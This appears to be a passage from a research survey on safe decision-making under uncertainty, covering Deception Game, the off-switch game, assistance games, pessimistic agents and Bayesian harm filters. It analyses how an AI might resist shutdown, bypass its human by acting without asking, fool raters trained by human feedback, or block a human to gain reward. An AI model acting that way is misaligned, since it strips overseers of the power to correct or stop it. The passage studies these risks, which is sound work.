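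The proposition doesn't require the robot to identify the person's true type or give it much probability. For example, a Segway rider who never exceeds walking pace does not violate the proposition's hypothesis, even if the car is nearly certain that the rider is on foot. The robot can use any rule to update its belief, Bayesian or not, provided that the analysis uses the same rule.

The earlier example of the person 10 metres from the road shows what this adds. Suppose the car initially considers a pedestrian and a rider equally likely, and ε is 0.2. Hu and colleagues model the speed of each type as a bell curve centred on the middle of its range, which is 0 for the pedestrian and 4 metres per second for the rider. If both curves have a standard deviation of 4 metres per second, standing still is 1.65 times as likely for a pedestrian as for a rider. After three observations of the person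 standing still, the probability of a rider falls to 0.18, which is below ε. The car then guards only against walking pace, so V rises from −6 to 6 and the car sets off.

The person can keep the car uncertain about their type by moving towards the road at 2 metres per second, which is equally likely for both types and so leaves the odds unchanged. But this also brings them to the car's path in five seconds, so in this example nobody can stay both ambiguous and at a distance for long. An analysis that holds the car's belief fixed misses this constraint.

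### A pedestrian or a Segway rider

Hu and colleagues describe a simulated encounter in which a car did not know at first whether the person crossing ahead was a pedestrian or a Segway rider. For the first 4.4 seconds, the person hid their type by alternating between the movements of the two. The car then deliberately steered left. The person, who was trying to cause a collision, responded by moving in the one direction that a Segway rider in this model cannot go, which revealed that they were a pedestrian. A pedestrian is much slower than a rider in the opposite direction, so the car could safely turn right and pass in front.

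The turn to the left is an example of dual control. The worst-case controller in the previous section did best not to probe, but this car gains from probing even in the worst case, because the opponent must either drop the disguise or give up the chance of a collision.

### Failure rates in simulation

Hu and colleagues compared their policy with three others. The best-guess policy acts as if the most likely type were the true one. The contingency policy permanently drops any type that falls below the threshold. The robust policy guards against all types throughout.

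The first experiment simplified the crossing to five dimensions, few enough to solve on a grid. It tested each policy on the same 1,000 scenarios, with random starting positions, priors and hidden types. When the person's actions satisfied the inference hypothesis, the best-guess policy failed in 11% of trials and the contingency policy in 3.1%. The robust and Deception Game policies never failed. The average completion time was 4.73 seconds for the Deception Game car, 6.27 for the robust car and 4.49 for the best-guess car. Learning therefore removed about 87% of the delay that full robustness added relative to the best-guess policy, without reducing safety.

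This is the best evidence for the approach, because the solution was close to exact and the trials agree with the proof. When the person could break the hypothesis, the robust policy still never failed, but the contingency policy failed in 3.7% of trials, compared with 3.3% for the Deception Game policy. The difference is four trials, which could be chance, so the contingency policy's advantage over the simpler policy seems to depend almost entirely on the hypothesis.

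The second experiment used more realistic motion and added nine possible destinations for the person. The problem then had 18 dimensions, seven for the physical situation and eleven for the belief. Hu and colleagues trained the policies by reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves through trial and error, and trained adversaries to oppose them. The table gives the failure rate over 1,000 trials. The figure in brackets also includes trials where the car did not finish within 10 seconds.

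| Person | Best guess | Contingency | Robust | Deception Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary that respects the hypothesis | 40.7% (40.7%) | 31.2% (39.5%) | 22.3% (84.6%) | 5.7% (5.9%) |
| Adversary that may break the hypothesis | 62.5% (62.5%) | 51.3% (53.6%) | 8.1% (84.4%) | 36.4% (36.4%) |
| Adversary that ignores the car's belief | 5.2% (5.2%) | 1.5% (2.3%) | 7.4% (81.2%) | 1.0% (1.5%) |
| Person heading for a goal, with some randomness | 10.3% (10.3%) | 6.0% (14.5%) | 5.2% (54.5%) | 0.5% (0.7%) |

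The last row, which covers pedestrians who were simply going somewhere, may matter most in practice because few pedestrians try to cause a collision. The Deception Game car had the fewest failures with these pedestrians and nearly always finished.

The second row shows a serious problem. Once the adversary could break the hypothesis, the Deception Game car's failure rate rose from 5.7% to 36.4%, more than four times the robust car's 8.1%. The robust car was safer but often waited instead of acting, and it finished only 15.6% of those trials, compared with 63.6% for the Deception Game car. Most of us would still prefer the car that waits if the failures are collisions with people.

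The robust car sometimes failed, although a policy that guards against everything should not fail from a safe start. Some trials may have begun in states from which no policy was safe, and the trained networks only approximate the solution. The robust car also failed more often against the restricted adversary than against the unrestricted one. A perfect adversary could not do worse with more options, so at least one of these adversaries was some way from the worst case for the robust car. The same could be true of the adversaries in the other columns, in which case 5.7% is not an upper limit for the Deception Game car. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they can offer no theoretical guarantee when reinforcement learning produces the solution.

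The third experiment replaced the hand-made types with Motion Transformer, a pretrained neural network that predicts 64 possible paths for an oncoming car at each step. Each path's next action and probability take three numbers to describe, so the belief has 192 dimensions and the joint state has 200. At an intersection from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, the adversary suddenly turned left across the robot car. The Deception Game car had already slowed down and got through safely. The robust car also got through but swerved more violently. A car that only replanned after each new prediction crashed.

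In two further runs with different starting positions, the robust car left the road while trying to avoid the adversary. The experiment covered only one intersection and reported no failure rates, so it gives little evidence of how safe the method is at this scale. It shows that designers can apply the method even when the update rule is a neural network that nobody can write down as a formula. It also shows that such a belief can be fragile, because the adversary could shift the network's predictions dramatically by deviating slightly from the expected path.

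### A person who waits

A Segway rider could stand still beside the road until the car assigns a probability below ε to the person being a rider, then ride out in front of it at 8 metres per second. The inference hypothesis assumes this won't happen, so Proposition 1 gives no protection against it. The guarantee covers a deceiver who keeps the car unsure, like the person who alternated between two kinds of movement, but not one who first makes the car confident of something false and then behaves like the type the car has stopped guarding against.

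A rational opponent can have reason to mislead the agent. Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *State-Constrained Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information*, analyse games in which only one player knows a relevant fact. In their simplest example, two players each try to finish closer to a target than the other, but only the first knows which of two places is the target. The first player's best strategy is to act as if it does not know either until a critical time, then head for the target. They note that *Deception Game* does not show this structure. *On Type Deception in Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (2026) likewise finds that a player in a pursuit game gains by concealing its type while the other player has the advantage.

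In the game that Ghimire and colleagues study, the uninformed player knows how each type would behave at equilibrium, including how it would deceive. If every type would wait at first, waiting doesn't help the player tell them apart, so the player's belief doesn't change. The car in *Deception Game* treats standing still as evidence that the person is a pedestrian, which is reasonable for honest people but wrong for a rider who is waiting in order to mislead it. If the car's update rule allowed for such riders, the rider hypothesis would be much less likely to fall below the threshold. However, the car would then learn less from an innocent pedestrian who stood still, and might wait almost as long as the robust car. Some of the speed that the car gains from learning therefore comes from assuming that people aren't trying to deceive it.

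Hu and colleagues reply that the threshold, ε, is adjustable. A designer who has little confidence in the robot's inference can lower it, and at zero the car guards against every type regardless of its beliefs, which is the robust policy. They suggest choosing ε by testing the inference system on a large dataset. They add that the robot never rules out a type permanently. It guards against a type again as soon as that type's probability rises back above the threshold, and the analysis accounts for this in advance.

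These are fair points, but lowering the threshold gives less protection than one might hope. In the crossing example, a rider has to stand still for three observations to fall below a threshold of 0.2, six for 0.05, ten for 0.01 and fourteen for 0.001. At ten observations a second, a threshold 200 times lower makes the rider wait only about a second longer. A large dataset of ordinary traffic may not help much in choosing the threshold, since it will contain few people who were trying to fool a car. Even a threshold of zero covers only the types on the designer's list, so it would not cover a cyclist doing 10 metres per second, who is faster than any of them.

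The longer the deceiver has waited, the less it helps that types can return. If the rider sets off after three observations, a single observation at full speed brings the odds back to even. If the rider first stands still for six seconds, the car makes sixty observations in favour of a pedestrian and then needs twenty at full speed to bring the probability of a rider back above 0.2. That takes two seconds, in which the rider covers 16 metres. A designer could reduce the delay by keeping the probability of a rider from falling below 0.1, so that one observation would again be enough. The update rule of Bansal and colleagues already has a term for people whose behaviour changes over time, which could serve the same purpose, and Proposition 1 would still apply. Even then, the car might notice the rider too late to stop.

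Hu and colleagues give one example of a successful recovery. The car initially assigned a probability of 0.92 to the person not crossing the road and 0.01 to each of eight other destinations, all below a threshold of 0.05. The person crossed anyway, then turned back abruptly towards a destination that the car had stopped considering, which broke the hypothesis. The car corrected its belief in time to pass safely. In the same situation, the best-guess and contingency cars hit the person, while the robust car stopped and did not get through within 10 seconds. Recovery can therefore work, but the failure rate of 36.4% suggests that it often comes too late against a trained adversary.

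Hu has since written that the hypothesis may be too strong in practice, because inference can lag behind events and designers can choose the thresholds or action sets badly. In 475 of 20,000 simulated encounters with an adversary, the person acted outside the set of actions the car was guarding against, and 338 of those encounters (71%) ended in failure. Only 100 of the other 19,525 (0.5%) did. Hu responds with a statistical certificate that does not assume the hypothesis.

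Wrongly excluding a type is more dangerous for a value-learning agent than for a car. A car that wrongly stops guarding against riders causes harm only if the person then rides out, and the first movement gives some warning. An assistant tidying a user's drive might wrongly drop the hypothesis that the user wants the old files kept, through bad luck or dishonest feedback. It can then delete the files without the user first doing anything surprising that would bring the hypothesis back.

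## Deference that comes from uncertainty about preferences

An assistant that asks before deleting anything can hold a mistaken belief without doing harm, because the user can say no. A designer could require it to ask, but Stuart Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, argue that an assistant would ask without such a rule if it aimed only to give people what they want and was unsure what that is. Its uncertainty would give it a reason to leave decisions to them, including the decision to switch it off.

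The argument responds to the worry that a machine with a fixed goal could resist shutdown even without a survival instinct, because it can't finish its task once it is off. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) restates the three principles he proposes as a remedy: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

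### Assistance games

An assistance game is a model in which a person and a machine share one objective that only the person knows. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, and probabilities for how the state changes. It also has a reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which depends on the state s, the human's action aᴴ, the robot's action aᴿ and the human's type θ, which here is what the human wants. Both players receive the same reward, but the robot starts with only a prior over θ. The best pair of policies maximises

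E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ) ]

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later rewards.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots that rewards a model for answers people rate highly. A model trained this way can gain by fooling its raters. In an assistance game, the reward depends on θ, not on the human's opinion of the robot, so a trick that only makes bad work look good earns no reward.

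If the designer fixes a model of how the human behaves, the robot's side of the game becomes a partially observable Markov decision process in which θ is the hidden part of the state, so the robot faces a dual control problem.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the question of shutdown to one decision. A robot is considering an action worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. Both players receive the payoff in the table.

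| Robot's move | Human would switch it off | Human would let it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose and wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Without the human's help, the robot can expect the larger of E[U] and 0. Let π(U) be the probability that the human lets an action of value U go ahead. The robot's incentive to defer is the difference between what it expects from waiting and the best it can expect otherwise:

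Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}

Theorem 1 assumes a rational human, who lets the action go ahead exactly when U is zero or more. Then Δ is never negative, and it is strictly positive if the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

The proof assumes a rational human, so waiting yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, which is max(U, 0). This is never less than U or 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. Waiting improves on acting at once by avoiding the harm when U is negative, and on switching off by keeping the benefit when U is positive. Δ is the smaller of these two average gains.

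This is the value of information again, because the robot learns from the human's decision whether U is positive before the action has any effect. For example, the file assistant might be 0.964 sure that the user wants the files deleted. With the earlier values of 1 for a wanted deletion and −20 for an unwanted one, it expects about 0.25 from deleting at once and 0.964 from asking a user who always answers correctly. Δ is therefore about 0.71, so the assistant asks, although it would delete the files if it could not ask.

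The result requires the human's choice to depend on U. If a coin toss decided whether the action went ahead, waiting would be worth some fraction of E[U], which can't exceed the larger of E[U] and 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a shutdown to a lightning strike, from which the robot learns nothing about whether its plan was good.

Corollary 1 covers a robot that is certain of U. If the human is rational, Δ is zero, because the human will do exactly what the robot would have done. The robot is then indifferent, and any small disadvantage to waiting would make it prefer to act alone. If the human might choose wrongly, Δ is −U(1 − π(U)) when U is positive and −|U|π(U) when U is negative, so the robot does worse by deferring.

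### How much uncertainty is enough

Suppose the robot's belief about U is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the human is rational. Let φ be the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative probability. Integrating u times the density over positive values of u gives the value of waiting:

E[max(U, 0)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)

If μ is positive, the alternative is to act, so we subtract μ. Since Φ(μ/σ) − 1 = −Φ(−μ/σ), this leaves σφ(μ/σ) − μΦ(−μ/σ). If μ is negative, the alternative is worth 0 and the first term is already −|μ|Φ(−|μ|/σ). Both cases give

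Δ = σφ(μ/σ) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/σ)

With μ = σ = 1, Δ is 0.242 − 0.159, or about 0.083. The robot expects 1 from acting and 1.083 from waiting. If σ is 2, Δ rises to about 0.40, and if σ is 0.5, it falls to 0.004. As the robot keeps learning, σ shrinks and it will have less and less reason to defer.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then let the human make mistakes, mostly when little is at stake:

π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β))

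The human is almost always right when β is near zero and chooses almost at random when β is very large. Suppose β = 1 and the robot is certain that U = 1. The human lets the action go ahead with probability 0.73, so waiting is worth 0.73, while acting is worth 1. The difference, Δ, is about −0.27, so the robot doesn't defer.

A robot is sometimes right not to defer. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. But the robot makes the same calculation whether or not its confidence is justified, and people most need to be able to stop a robot when it is certain for bad reasons.

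Uncertainty can outweigh human error if there is enough of it. With β = 1 and a mean of 1, Δ is about −0.13 when σ is 1, reaches zero when σ is about 1.4, and is about 0.21 when σ is 2. For Gaussian beliefs in general, Theorem 2 gives

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|Pr(C)

where π′ is the rate at which the human's approval rises with U, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random. The first is what it gains because the human is more likely to approve better actions.

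Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested whether a designer could make a robot safer by making it less certain, using a version of the game where the robot first gets a noisy estimate of U. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. More uncertainty than that strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. There is a related trade-off between following orders and acting on what the robot thinks the person wants. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a robot that acts on what it thinks the person wants can do better than one that follows orders when the person is not perfectly rational, so blind obedience is not the best policy for a robot with a good model of that person.

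Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumptions of a Gaussian belief and a particular pattern of mistakes. They show that five numbers are enough to find the robot's best move. These are the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each case. It follows that waiting beats acting at once when

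Pr(bad) × Pr(human stops it, if bad) × average harm > Pr(good) × Pr(human stops it, if good) × average benefit

Suppose the user of the file assistant gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. If the probability that the user wants the deletion is 0.964, the left side is about 0.64 and the right side is about 0.10, so the assistant still asks. Above a probability of about 0.994, it deletes without asking.

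The kind of mistake matters as well as the rate. A user who clicks "yes" to every request never stops any deletion, good or bad, so both sides are zero and the assistant gains nothing by asking. This seems a likely way for deference to fail in practice, since people who get many approval requests may well stop reading them.

### When the robot has to learn the preferences

In the original game the robot's belief is given, but Benavoli and colleagues have the robot learn it. The human first sends the robot a set of choices between pairs of options, such as risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The robot infers the human's utility function from these choices using a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives an estimate and a margin of uncertainty for every recipe. It then decides whether to switch to a new recipe at once, keep the old one, or let the human decide.

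Benavoli and colleagues confirm that deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives. They also consider a human with bounded rationality, who sometimes misjudges which of two options is better. A robot that is certain of this human's preferences never defers, and an uncertain robot defers only if its uncertainty is large enough to outweigh the human's mistakes.

They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot saw 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the utility function never deferred, as the proof implies. Three others, which approximated the full range of plausible utility functions in different ways, sometimes deferred, and the differences between them were fairly small. This second result is more useful because it suggests that a rough measure of uncertainty may be good enough.

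Benavoli and colleagues conclude that systems built on models without a measure of uncertainty risk disabling their own off switches. This goes somewhat further than their mathematics supports, because they count any failure to defer as disabling the switch. An assistant that deletes files without asking hasn't necessarily touched its off switch, and the user may still be able to stop it halfway. The original game has the same limitation, since the robot has no option to act while leaving the switch working, and there is no penalty for disabling it. These results are therefore better evidence about when a robot will ask than about when it will tamper with its off switch.

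In reality, each message also reduces the human's utility. With this loss included, a robot without uncertainty never defers, even to a rational human, because the loss breaks the tie in Corollary 1. An uncertain robot defers only if Δ exceeds the loss. With μ = σ = 1, a loss of 0.1 would be enough to make it act without asking. Benavoli and colleagues advise people who value the off switch not to penalise the robot for communicating.

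People may also be unable to rank two options. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out that if a robot forces someone to choose between incomparable options, that person may choose differently on different days. The robot will take this for irrationality, which weakens its reason to defer. They recommend letting people leave such comparisons open. They also propose giving shutdown strict priority over the task, an approach that does not rely on uncertainty.

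### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In all these versions, the human knows at least as much as the robot about whether the action is good. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes that assumption. Both players still want the same thing and the human is perfectly rational, but each has some private information.

In one of their examples, an assistant has code to delete files on a user's computer. The computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only the user knows which. The assistant can see whether the code is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. The table gives the payoff from running the code, and not running it is worth 0.

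| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user can't tell which code it has. On version 1.0 the average payoff is −1, so the user refuses, and on version 2.0 it is 2, so the user agrees, which gives an expected payoff of 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, but the expected payoff rises to 7/4. This is the only optimal pair of policies. So a robot that fully shares a rational human's goal sometimes acts without asking them.

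This result depends partly on the assistant being unable to tell the user which code it has. A user who knows the assistant's policy can infer from being asked that the code is modern. But if the assistant could say which code it has, the user could make the right decision in all four cases. The assistant could then always ask, and the expected payoff would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the assistant can report everything it has observed, some optimal policy has it always defer. The same is true if the human knows everything relevant that the assistant knows. If instead the assistant knows everything relevant that the human knows, it never needs to defer.

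Partial remedies can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always asks if the user knows only the first digit of the version number. If the user knows the full number, the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant runs one of the two kinds of code without asking. Garber and colleagues also construct games in which the assistant defers less after it loses information. In other games, allowing it one more possible message makes it go from always waiting to almost never waiting.

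Garber and colleagues argue that bypassing the human can be harmful even when it raises the human's average payoff. The payoff function may leave out part of what people care about, so the policy with the highest payoff isn't always the best one. They say they don't know how common such games are in practice. Their examples are still a serious problem for the hope that shared goals and a rational human are enough to ensure deference, especially since advanced systems are likely to know many things their users don't.

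### Solving assistance games

These small games can be solved by hand, but realistic ones need approximations, and an approximation may lose the property that made the robot correctable. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* gives an example in which a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to finish a shape. One possible target needs two more blocks at the side, while the other needs one at the side and one on top. A common approximation is to have the robot assume that the person chooses each move as if working alone. Placing a block at the side is then the only sensible move for the first target and one of two for the second, so when the robot sees the person do this, it doubles the odds it gives the first target.

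If the robot starts with a probability of 0.25 for the first target, a block at the side raises this only to 0.4, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side, and the shape is wrong again. Whenever the starting probability is below one third, the person has no move that gets the first shape built, even though the robot is uncertain and its only aim is to help. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* avoids this by having the robot assume that the person takes its reaction into account. A block at the side then signals the first target, and a perfectly rational person can correct the robot whatever its prior, as long as that prior gives every target a nonzero probability. In games where every goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty, one round of this reasoning gives an exact solution.

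Other researchers have looked for methods that work on larger problems. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms that let both players learn near-optimal policies over repeated interactions. Laidlaw and colleagues ran the most ambitious experiment, an assistance game in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The human wants to build a particular house, and the assistant must help without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier studies had fewer than 20 possible goals. Each correct block earns a point and each incorrect one loses a point.

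PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, learned to do almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues think the feedback it received was too noisy, because most early guesses about the house were wrong and the shared reward also depended on what the human did. Their own method, AssistanceZero, uses a neural network to predict the finished house and the human's next move, and a separate search procedure, adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero, to plan from these predictions.

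The assistant also needed a realistic simulated human to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people and trained a network to imitate them. The network built too slowly on its own, so they combined it with planning. The table shows how this simulated human did with different assistants.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
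|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the human's next actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that imitated an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. When a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the others of the same kind, although nobody had programmed it to do so.

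This is good evidence that a machine can act usefully under uncertainty about an enormous number of possible goals. It is much weaker evidence about safety, because the game has no off switch, the assistant can undo a wrong block, and Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare their method with full reinforcement learning from human feedback. They also note that one change they made to help PPO, rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, could let the assistant gain by preventing the human from building.

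Laidlaw and colleagues suggested applying the same approach to language models, and *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) has since done a version of this without further training. Its agent, REVOIR, uses a language model to list what the user might mean, simulates the user's answer to a possible question, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. On household tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences. A model the benchmark's developers had fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. On ambiguous questions, ordinary reasoning models generally asked for less clarification as their reasoning effort increased.

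The users in these tests were simulated, and REVOIR looks only one question ahead. When users could correct an answer afterwards, REVOIR asked fewer questions and relied more on their corrections. That is sensible when answering a question, but an assistant can't rely on later corrections when it deletes files without a backup.

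## Acting on the worst hypothesis that remains plausible

The robot in the off-switch game averages over its beliefs, so a hypothesis that predicts harm has less influence as its probability falls. A pessimistic agent instead relies on the worst hypothesis it can't yet dismiss, and if that hypothesis predicts harm, the agent asks for help or refuses to act. It needs a rule for when it may dismiss a hypothesis.

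### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent of this kind. At each step it acts, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses are world-models, each of which gives the probability of the next observation and reward after any history. Cohen and Hutter don't assume that situations ever repeat or that the agent can undo its mistakes.

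A number β between 0 and 1 sets the degree of pessimism. The agent ranks its world-models by their current probability and takes them from the top until their total exceeds β. It then chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest. Suppose three models have probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. A bold plan would earn 0.9, 0.8 and 0 in them, and a modest plan would earn 0.6 in each. With β = 0.95, the agent keeps the first two models and prefers the bold plan, which earns at least 0.8 in both. With β = 0.99, it keeps all three and prefers the modest plan. An agent that averaged reward over all three models, weighted by probability, would choose the bold plan, with an expected reward of 0.874.

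Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent also has a mentor, either a human or a policy that designers know to be safe. At each step, the agent randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and uses them to calculate how much reward the mentor would get. If this exceeds the worst-case value of the agent's own best plan by more than a random positive margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses whenever every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

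Cohen and Hutter prove that if the true world-model and the mentor's true policy are among those the agent considers, the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and the probability that the agent defers to the mentor goes to zero. Both results hold because the world-models that stay near the top of the ranking come to predict the consequences of the agent's policy correctly, so the worst case among them approaches the true one. The agent can also outperform its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½, and the agent learns to take the better action more than half the time. The proofs don't establish how long this takes.

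### How far the true hypothesis can fall

The agent could still dismiss the true theory after a run of misleading evidence. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) limits this risk with a result that Cohen and Hutter also use. With probability at least 1 − δ, the probability that the agent assigns to the true theory never falls below δ times its prior probability.

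The proof follows the inverse of that probability. Let b be the probability that the agent now gives to the truth, P(o) the true probability of observation o, and Q(o) the agent's own average prediction. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of the truth is b × P(o)/Q(o). The expected value of its inverse is therefore

Σₒ P(o) × Q(o)/(b × P(o)) = Σₒ Q(o)/b ≤ 1/b

The true probabilities cancel, and since the agent's predictions add up to 1, the inverse doesn't rise on average. For example, if the user wants the old files kept and the assistant gives this a probability of 0.1, the inverse is 10. The assistant has a 0.75 chance of seeing a sign for keeping the files, which would lower the inverse to 4, and a 0.25 chance of seeing a sign for deletion, which would raise it to 28. The average is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 28 = 10.

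Under Ville's inequality, a positive quantity that doesn't rise on average has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a share price. If the price had more than a δ chance of reaching that level, an investor could make an expected profit by buying the share and waiting for it to get there.

For the file assistant, δ = 0.05 gives a threshold of 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. The assistant dismisses "kept" once it has seen three more signs for deletion than for keeping, which lowers the probability of "kept" to 0.004. If the user does want the files kept, the chance that the assistant ever dismisses "kept" is 1 in 27, or 3.7%, which is within the 5% limit. With the threshold of 0.05 from the first section, a single sign for deletion is enough, and the chance of ever making this mistake rises to 1 in 3.

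The limit holds whichever hypothesis is true, so the prior doesn't have to match how common each kind of user is. If half of all users want their files kept, the assistant still wrongly dismisses that hypothesis for only 3.7% of them. However, the model of evidence has to be right, so the result doesn't protect a car from a Segway rider who waits in order to mislead it.

### Events that have never happened before

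Cohen and Hutter use the result to show that their agent probably won't cause certain disasters, even if nobody has described them to it. Let E be an event that has never happened. The agent's world-models include a twin of the true one, identical except that all rewards are zero forever once E happens. Until then both models make the same predictions, so the twin's probability stays at a fixed fraction c of the true model's. If β is high enough to keep the twin in the set, any plan that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent will then choose another plan or hand over to the mentor.

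If w is the prior of the true model, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c × w)

This can require extreme pessimism. With w = 0.001 and c = 0.01, a 95% guarantee needs β = 0.9999995. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the agent already assigns the truth a much higher probability when it starts acting. If w were 0.5, β = 0.99975 would be enough.

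The designers don't need to define E or even be able to recognise it, but a computer must be able to check for it within set limits of time and memory, so that the twin is among the agent's models. The mentor could still cause E, so the guarantee depends on the mentor avoiding it. The theorem also doesn't distinguish disasters from harmless novelties. For example, reaching step one million is an event that can't have happened earlier, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably hand that step to its mentor.

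### A bound on the chance of harm

Bengio and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a filter that checks another system's actions. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, all compatible with the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule that member. If the committee instead acts only when its most worried member considers the risk acceptable, the true risk must be acceptable too. Real theories are not equally plausible, so the filter needs a threshold for how plausible a theory must be before the filter takes it into account.

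The threshold for taking a theory into account is just under δ times the true theory's prior probability. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior probability stays above this threshold at all times. The highest chance of harm predicted by any theory above the threshold is then at least as high as the true chance. Designers don't know which theory is true, so in practice they need a lower bound on its prior.

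If the true theory has a prior of 0.001 and δ is 0.05, the filter must account for every theory with a probability above 0.00005. Suppose one theory has a probability of 0.0001 and predicts a 30% chance of harm from an action, while all the others predict none. The average predicted harm is 0.0001 × 0.3, or 0.003%. A filter that allowed average risks of up to 1% would permit the action, but the pessimistic filter blocks it. If the agent's probabilities are accurate, then in 9,999 of 10,000 such cases the theory that predicts harm is wrong and the filter has blocked a harmless action.

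If all the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the true theory eventually becomes the most probable. The filter can then use the single theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm. Bengio and colleagues consider this assumption about the observations unrealistic, and their proof doesn't establish how many observations are enough.

One experiment tested several filters in a simulated game with ten options. Each option's average reward depended on a hidden list of ten zeros and ones, so there were 1,024 theories, each with a prior probability of about 0.001. The game lasted up to 25 steps, but a reward above a certain limit caused an explosion and ended it. The agent favoured options with high expected rewards, which made an explosion more likely.

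Over 10,000 games per setting, a pessimistic filter with a threshold near zero had few explosions but refused almost everything and collected little reward. With a threshold near 1, it rarely refused anything and explosions were frequent. At thresholds in between, it performed much like a filter that used the average prediction, and sometimes did worse on both explosions and reward. The averaging filter had no explosions when its limit on risk was low enough.

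This is weak support for pessimism, since a 95% guarantee in this game requires a threshold of about 0.00005, near the end of the range where the filter was least useful. But the test also favoured averaging, because the hidden list was drawn from the same prior that the filters used, so the average was the correct probability of harm. Pessimism should help most when the prior is wrong, which this experiment did not test.

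### Leaving risky actions to an advisor

An agent can also be cautious without predicting harm. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) starts from a choice between two actions. One earns a reward of 1 every round, and the other leads to a trap, where the agent earns nothing and can never leave. If the agent doesn't know which action is which, no algorithm can guarantee that it will avoid the trap.

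Kosoy therefore adds an advisor who never enters traps and who takes the best long-term action with at least some small probability. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes both the world and how the advisor would behave in it. The agent draws a hypothesis at random and follows the best plan under it for a while. Before each action, if any hypothesis it still considers implies that the advisor would never take that action, the agent lets the advisor act instead and learns from what it does.

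The agent discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold η. With N equally likely hypotheses, the true one has prior 1/N, so η is ηN times that prior. By the earlier result, the chance of discarding the true hypothesis is therefore about ηN. The quantity ηN also appears in Kosoy's upper bound on regret (how much less the agent earns than the best possible policy). The agent's average regret goes to zero as it plans further ahead. Planning 10,000 times as far ahead lowers the bound on average regret by a factor of ten, while the number of delegations grows only about tenfold.

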